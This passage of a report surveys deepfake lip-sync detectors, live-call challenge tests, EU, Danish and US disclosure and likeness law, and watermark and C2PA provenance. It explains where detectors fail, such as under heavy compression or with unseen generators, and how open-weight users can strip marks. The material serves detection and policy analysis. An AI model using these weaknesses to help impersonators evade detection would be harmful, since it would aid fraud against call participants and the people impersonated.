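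Abrupt movement turned out to be a better sign. For each point, LADDER takes one second of movement and calculates four numbers:

σ_k = standard deviation of the k-th difference between frames, for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3

The first, σ_0, measures how far the point moves. The others measure variation in its speed, its acceleration and its jerk, which is how suddenly the acceleration changes. LADDER then compares the later numbers with the first:

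slope_k = log(σ_k ÷ σ_0)

If a mouth opens twice as wide with the same rhythm, all four numbers double and the slopes stay the same. Small jitters from frame to frame barely affect σ_0 but raise σ_3 a lot, which makes the slope steeper. The ratio σ_3 ÷ σ_0 was 3% to 38% higher in fakes than in real videos for all five generators tested.

LADDER adds this slope score to the score of a small trained network. The slope score's settings come only from real videos, so it can't overfit to one generator's fakes.

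#### Frame rate as a false clue

Differences between frames depend on the frame rate. In PolyGlotFake, a collection of fakes in seven languages, more of the real French videos than the fake ones run at 30 FPS, while in Russian it is the other way round. A detector could therefore do well or badly on a language just because of frame rate. Chen and Xu first converted all the videos to 25 FPS. This weakened the link between frame rate and accuracy, but it lowered AUC by about 0.05 on lightly compressed video, because the conversion also removes some fast movement that helps detection.

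After conversion, LADDER's average AUC for the seven languages was 0.850, ranging from 0.798 for Russian to 0.960 for Japanese.

#### Video compression does real damage

Chen and Xu directly tested video compression on the LipSyncTIMIT collection, using the common H.264 video format at a moderate setting (CRF 23) and a heavy one (CRF 40). Three of the five generators did not appear in LADDER's training data. The LIPINC-V2 detector uses pictures of the mouth. Xception is an older image network that Chen and Xu trained on the same videos as LADDER.

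| AUC | LADDER | LIPINC-V2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five generators, moderate compression | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.883 |
| Three unseen generators, moderate compression | 0.878 | 0.919 | 0.824 |
| All five generators, heavy compression | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Three unseen generators, heavy compression | 0.624 | 0.711 | 0.650 |

LADDER is not much better than guessing when a video is heavily compressed and comes from an unfamiliar generator, and on IP-LAP its AUC was exactly 0.5. It copes better with strong blur, which cut its AUC only to 0.887, while Xception fell to 0.606 because it relies on fine texture.

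#### A good AUC can hide a useless detector

AUC measures how well a detector ranks videos, but a service using the detector must also choose a threshold for flagging them. Chen and Xu set LADDER's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of real videos like those it trained on. At the same threshold, it flagged 15% of the real videos in LipSyncTIMIT at moderate compression and 26% at heavy compression. Across the seven languages, it flagged between 35% and 78% of real videos, so speakers of some languages would be wrongly flagged far more often than others.

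Adjusting LADDER's threshold with 20 real videos from the new setting reduced false alarms to at most 3.5% of real videos. But the stricter threshold also misses more fakes. After adjustment with 50 videos, LADDER caught only 13% of fakes from the diffusion system Diff2Lip and 2% of those from IP-LAP, even at moderate compression. Its AUC for IP-LAP was 0.793, which looks respectable despite the low detection rate.

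LADDER is at least fast enough for a call, since it processes a second of video in 138 ms on one core of an ordinary desktop processor.

### LoCC: rebuilding each frame of the mouth

Datta, Jia and Lyu (2026), in *LoCC*, turn a diffusion model into a detector. They train it only on real mouths, and it learns to predict a frame from the frames just before and after it:

predicted frame_t = model(frame_(t−1), frame_(t+1))

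error_t = frame_t − predicted frame_t

In a real video, the mouth moves smoothly enough that a frame can be predicted closely from its neighbours. The prediction tends to be less accurate in a lip-synced video. LoCC trains a large network to recognise these errors over five frames, then uses it to train a smaller one to classify each frame separately. This lets LoCC find a fake passage in an otherwise genuine video, such as a few replaced words.

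LoCC had an AUC of 0.99 on FakeAVCeleb, the collection it was trained on, and 0.98 on KoDF, a collection of Korean fakes it was not trained on, which suggests that it does not depend on English speech. Finding the exact edges of an edit is harder. LoCC was tested on this with AV-Deepfake1M, a large collection of partly altered videos. Its average precision, a measure of how reliably it finds the edits, was 41% when a detected passage had to overlap the true one by at least half, and 0.2% when the required overlap was 95%.

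Datta and colleagues say in their abstract that LoCC also generalises across compression levels, but they report no compression test. They give no results for recent diffusion generators, which may produce mouth movements smooth enough to be predictable.

### No tests on streaming diffusion systems

The three detectors use different collections and scores, so the table shows what their developers tested and does not rank them:

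| Detector | Familiar generators | Unfamiliar footage or generators | Compression | Streaming diffusion systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipDA | 98.3% accuracy | 78.8–95.5% accuracy | JPEG only, AUC 0.996 | none |
| LADDER | AUC 0.976 | AUC 0.878 | H.264, AUC 0.624 on unseen generators | none |
| LoCC | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.98 on Korean fakes | not reported | none |

None of the tests includes VASA-1, Live Avatar, LeapTalk, Lip Forcing or VidDub. The closest result is LipDA's 88.2% on Wan-S2V, the slow model from which Live Avatar was distilled. That result may not carry over to Live Avatar, because distillation seems to have made its motion slightly too fast, which could make detection easier or harder.

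### Challenge and response on a live call

On a live call, unlike in a recording, the other person can be checked by asking them to do something unexpected. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed this for suspicious calls. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) developed the idea for cloned voices, with software that checks that the caller did the task and that the voice stayed the same throughout.

Other methods test the video without asking the caller to do anything:

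- *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing* (2022) shows a pattern on the caller's screen and checks for its reflection in their eyes. The live fakes of the time did not reproduce it.
- *Shaking the Fake* (2024) uses active probes on smartphone video calls and reports over 95.2% accuracy in under five seconds.
- Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025), in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, estimate where on the screen a caller is looking and use this to detect fakes in two-person calls.

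A more recent experiment tested requested movements against live face swaps. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, ran 108 sessions with six volunteers. In 36 of them the volunteers appeared as themselves, and in 72 they wore someone else's face, using either of two public face-swapping programs. Each session went as follows:

1. The caller holds still for two seconds.
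2. The program asks for several actions in random order, usually six, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye with a hand. Each has a time limit.
3. One part of the program checks that the caller did what it asked.
4. Another part scores the picture for signs of a fake, using a detector that had never trained on either face-swapping program.

While callers held still, the detector's AUC was 0.878. Averaged over the requested actions, it was 0.988. Part of this gain may come simply from having more video to average, because the still period lasted only two seconds. The scores for single types of action are a fairer guide to whether movement helps:

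| What the caller does | Fakes from DeepFaceLive | Fakes from FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holds still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changes expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turns or leans the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covers part of the face with a hand | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combines two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Head movement improved detection most consistently, which fits the advice from Hong Kong police to ask a caller to turn their head, but with only six volunteers the improvement could be due to chance. Covering the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect, perhaps because the program is designed to cope with objects in front of the face. This was the only difference too large for chance to explain easily. A test that worked against older software can therefore stop working, and Firc and colleagues recommend rechecking each test as the fakes change.

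The complete system was right in 94.4% of sessions. It accepted two of the 72 fake sessions (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine ones (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true error rates could be several times higher or lower. All six volunteers also came from the same broad ethnic group.

Firc and colleagues also found that genuine callers took a median of 3.1 s to complete an action, compared with 4.0 s for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 s for FaceFusion. Time alone gave an AUC of 0.732, so it is a useful extra clue but a poor test by itself. A slow connection or a hesitant caller would also add a second. The researchers excluded sessions in which a caller ran out of time, which may have shrunk or exaggerated the difference.

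A person without detection software can expose a recording by making an unexpected request, but would have to notice a flaw in the picture to recognise a live face swap. Firc and colleagues did not test whether people can notice such flaws.

They also did not test portrait animation. A face driven only by speech should fail a request to turn its head, because the audio contains no instruction to do so. Some systems, including VASA-1, accept separate controls for head or gaze, but it is unknown how well they would respond to a live request.

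## Disclosure and likeness law in the EU, Denmark and the United States

The law can require whoever makes a synthetic video of a person to disclose that it is synthetic, or it can give the person shown a right to object. The European Union has mainly required disclosure, through Article 50 of its AI Act, while Denmark and the United States have worked on a right to object.

### What Article 50 requires

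The AI Act separates providers, who develop an AI system and market it under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally. Three of Article 50's duties matter for talking faces:

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that converse with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate or alter content | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
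| 50(4) | Deployers | Tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial | 2 August 2026 |

The later date comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. It gave existing systems four extra months to comply with the marking duty only. All three duties have therefore applied to both old and new systems since 2 December 2026. The same regulation postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

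Most of the detail below comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

#### The provider's mark

A provider must mark its output and give people a way to check for the mark. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other providers' methods, as far as technically feasible.

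Routine editing and changes that don't substantially alter the content are exempt from marking. The Commission treats noise reduction, colour correction and machine translation of text as exempt, but requires marking for face replacement and for realistic speech in a specific person's voice.

Another exemption covers video that people watch as it is generated and that nobody records or shares. It applies only where marking is not technically feasible and viewers know that the content is synthetic, so it could cover a game character but not an impostor on a video call.

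#### The deployer's label

Article 50(4) covers realistic pictures, sound and video of people, places or events that someone could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". It applies even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. Viewers must be able to notice the deployer's label without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark does not meet this requirement.

Films, satire and other evidently creative works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. People acting in a purely personal capacity have no labelling duty, even if they post a deepfake on social media. The exception for editor-reviewed material applies only to text. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) makes this unclear by describing the duty as covering unreviewed deepfakes on matters of public interest.

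Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities.

#### The code of practice

Independent experts wrote a voluntary code that shows companies how to meet the marking and labelling duties. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission gave its opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate the next day. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

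Signing the code makes it easier for companies to show that they comply, but such codes give no presumption of conformity under the amending regulation. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions from regulators.

### A translated lecture and a fake executive

If a university dubs a recorded lecture into Spanish with a clone of the lecturer's voice and matching lip movements, the company that supplies the dubbing system has to mark the video, because cloning the voice goes beyond translating text. This applies even if the lecturer approves the result.

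The university is the deployer, rather than the employee who runs the software. It probably has to label the video too. The lecturer's consent doesn't change this, because the definition of a deepfake depends on how the video appears to viewers. Even if the translation is faithful, the video seems to show the lecturer speaking Spanish, which never happened, and the Commission treats authenticity as a separate question from truth. Its examples of deepfakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff.

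The label should appear at the start, and again later if people are likely to join partway through. A note that viewers can easily overlook is not enough, so YouTube's "auto-dubbed" line in the video description may be too little for a lip-synced dub. A platform that dubs videos by default may itself be the deployer, because the Commission assigns that role based on who decides to use the system. A platform that only hosts the finished file is not a deployer.

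Suppose a finance employee in Paris joins a call with a synthetic version of the company's finance chief. The video is plainly a deepfake. The personal-use exclusion is unlikely to exempt the fraudster, because the Commission counts any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. The duty to label the video therefore applies, even to a fraudster outside the EU who targets someone inside it.

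A labelling requirement is useless against impersonation fraud, because a victim who saw the label would know the video was fake. Criminal law already prohibits the fraud, and a fine for omitting the label matters only if the police find the person responsible.

The provider's mark is slightly more likely to help, because the fraudster might use a commercial service that adds one automatically. But the Commission interprets the marking duty as giving people a result when they choose to check. No rule requires the call software to look for a mark and warn the employee. Services that only transmit content are encouraged but not required to preserve marks and help people detect them.

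If the fraudster speaks through the fake face, Article 50(1) probably does not apply, because it covers conversations with an AI system and the employee is talking to a person. It would apply if the caller were fully synthetic.

### Rights over a face and a voice

Article 50 requires disclosure but not consent. A labeled deepfake can satisfy the article even if the person shown objects, although data-protection law or national law may forbid the video. Denmark proposed a more direct right for the person shown.

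In 2025 the Danish government drafted an amendment to the Copyright Act that would stop others from sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice with the public without consent. The protection would last during the person's life and for 50 years after their death. Performers would get similar protection against imitations of their performances, while parody and satire would remain lawful. The government planned for the rules to start on 31 March 2026. Readers can check the current Copyright Act to see whether they took effect.

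In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes, or to threaten to do so. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

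The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and heirs could hold that right after death. It would also cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. It would make exceptions for news reporting, commentary and parody. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in both houses of Congress in April 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

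| Measure | What it covers | Who can act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Marking of synthetic content and labelling of deepfakes | Regulators, on their own initiative or after a complaint | In force |
| Danish amendment | Public sharing of realistic imitations of a face or voice | The person imitated, who could seek removal and compensation | Drafted in 2025, planned start March 2026 |
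| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images, real or fake | Prosecutors and the FTC, with removal requests from the person shown | In force, platform duties since May 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | Realistic replicas of a voice or likeness | The person replicated, their heirs or licensees | Bill, reintroduced April 2025 |

None of the three national measures applies well to a call from a fake executive. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images. The Danish draft and the American bill deal with replicas that reach the public, and a private call to one employee may not count. Even if it did, the right would belong to the executive whose face the fraudster copied, not to the company that lost the money.

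These measures are more useful against public videos, such as a deepfake of a celebrity promoting an investment. The person shown could ask a platform to remove the video without having to prove who made it.

An EU ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Unlike the American law, it applies to the systems themselves. A provider breaks it by marketing a system that is intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks adequate safeguards.

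### How marks and signed records work

A simple watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to each frame. A secret key determines whether each pixel becomes slightly lighter (+1) or darker (−1). To find the mark, a detector with the same key multiplies the frame by the pattern and takes the average:

score = average of [pattern × (brightness − average brightness)] ≈ strength of mark + chance error

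chance error ≈ spread of brightness ÷ √(number of pixels)

The brightness of a 512 × 512 pixel frame, on a scale from 0 to 255, might typically vary by 50. The chance error in the mark's score is then about 50 ÷ 512, or 0.1. A mark that changes each pixel by one level would score about 1, ten times the chance error, and viewers would not see it.

This mark consists of faint, fine detail, which video compression discards. If a tenth of it survives, the score falls to 0.1, which the detector can't distinguish from chance. Combining many frames helps less than expected, because neighbouring frames are so alike that their errors don't cancel. Resizing or cropping also shifts the pixels, so the pattern no longer lines up. Newer systems train one network to hide a mark and another to read it, and simulate compression and cropping during training.

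C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, takes another approach. It attaches a signed record to the file:

1. The program that makes the video writes a record of how it did so, for example that an AI model generated the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the video, a short code that changes if the data change at all, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key. A certificate links the key to a company or device.
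4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the video since, but not that the signer told the truth.

| What happens to the video | Watermark in the picture | Signed record in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Survives | Survives |
| A website re-encodes it | Often survives, but weaker | No longer matches, or disappears, unless the site signs a new record |
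| Someone records the screen | May survive | Lost |
| It plays in a live call | May survive, if compression is light | Lost, unless the call software signs the stream |

C2PA can partly make up for the loss of a signed record by pairing the record with a watermark that software can use to look up the original online. The Commission accepts less robust marks based on metadata, meaning information stored alongside the content, only in narrow cases such as a car's navigation system. This suggests a signed record alone will rarely be enough for a talking-head service.

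During a live call, the software receives a stream of pictures and compresses it again, so a record attached to a file never reaches the other person. A watermark could get through, but the recipient's software would have to look for it. A missing mark proves little, because most genuine cameras and calls don't add one.

### Open weights and what developers recommend

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can mark every video before the customer receives it. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, users run the program themselves and can remove the step that adds the mark. Developers can train a watermark into the model itself, but users can retrain the model or replace the part that carries it. For example, Cho and colleagues replaced the standard decoder in Lip Forcing with a much smaller one to gain speed, which would have removed any watermark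 that depended on the original decoder.

Open-source systems have no general exemption from Article 50. The Commission exempts providers of components, including models, that are not themselves AI systems, and only encourages them to build in marking. It is unclear whether this exemption covers releases such as Live Avatar, which include a program that generates finished video. A developer who counts as the provider of an AI system must add the mark, but an impersonator who downloads the program can still remove it.

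In an appendix to their paper, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that faster generation makes each manipulated video cheaper to produce and may "lower the barrier to misuse". Their small Lip Forcing model takes about 48 seconds to generate one minute of video at 25 FPS, compared with about 14 minutes for the 50-step model of the same size.

This saving hardly matters for a single recorded fraud like the one against Arup. It matters more for scams that need a separate video for each of thousands of victims, and for live calls, which the slower model can't support.

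Lip Forcing recommends visible or hidden watermarks, user authentication, and more research on detection. As with Live Avatar, anyone who downloads the larger Lip Forcing model can ignore the watermarking and authentication recommendations. Microsoft avoided this problem with VASA-1 by not releasing the model.

### Regulating tools, uses or platforms

Rules for tools, such as the provider's marking duty, cover relatively few companies but every video they generate, and they apply without proof of harm. The main objection is that they bind the developers who comply, while impersonators can turn to open models. That weakens the case for relying on marks but doesn't defeat it, because many people who misuse these tools will use the easiest service available, and marks also help honest users show what they changed.

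Rules on how synthetic video is used target the harm itself. Fraud is illegal whether it involves diffusion, a face swap or a good mimic, and a likeness right lets a lecturer approve a dub that a stranger could not lawfully publish without permission. But these rules are usually enforced only after the damage is done, and someone has to find the culprit, who may be abroad. Broad likeness rights can also threaten satire and reporting, so the exceptions in the Danish and American proposals matter a great deal.

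Platforms are easier to find than fraudsters and can remove a video while it is still spreading. The TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on this by giving platforms a 48-hour deadline for removal. Critics argue that the deadline encourages platforms to remove lawful material without checking it properly, particularly if the penalty for keeping a video is greater than for deleting it. Removal doesn't help with a private call, which is over before anyone can report it. Call services could check for marks and verify who is calling, but Article 50 does not require either.
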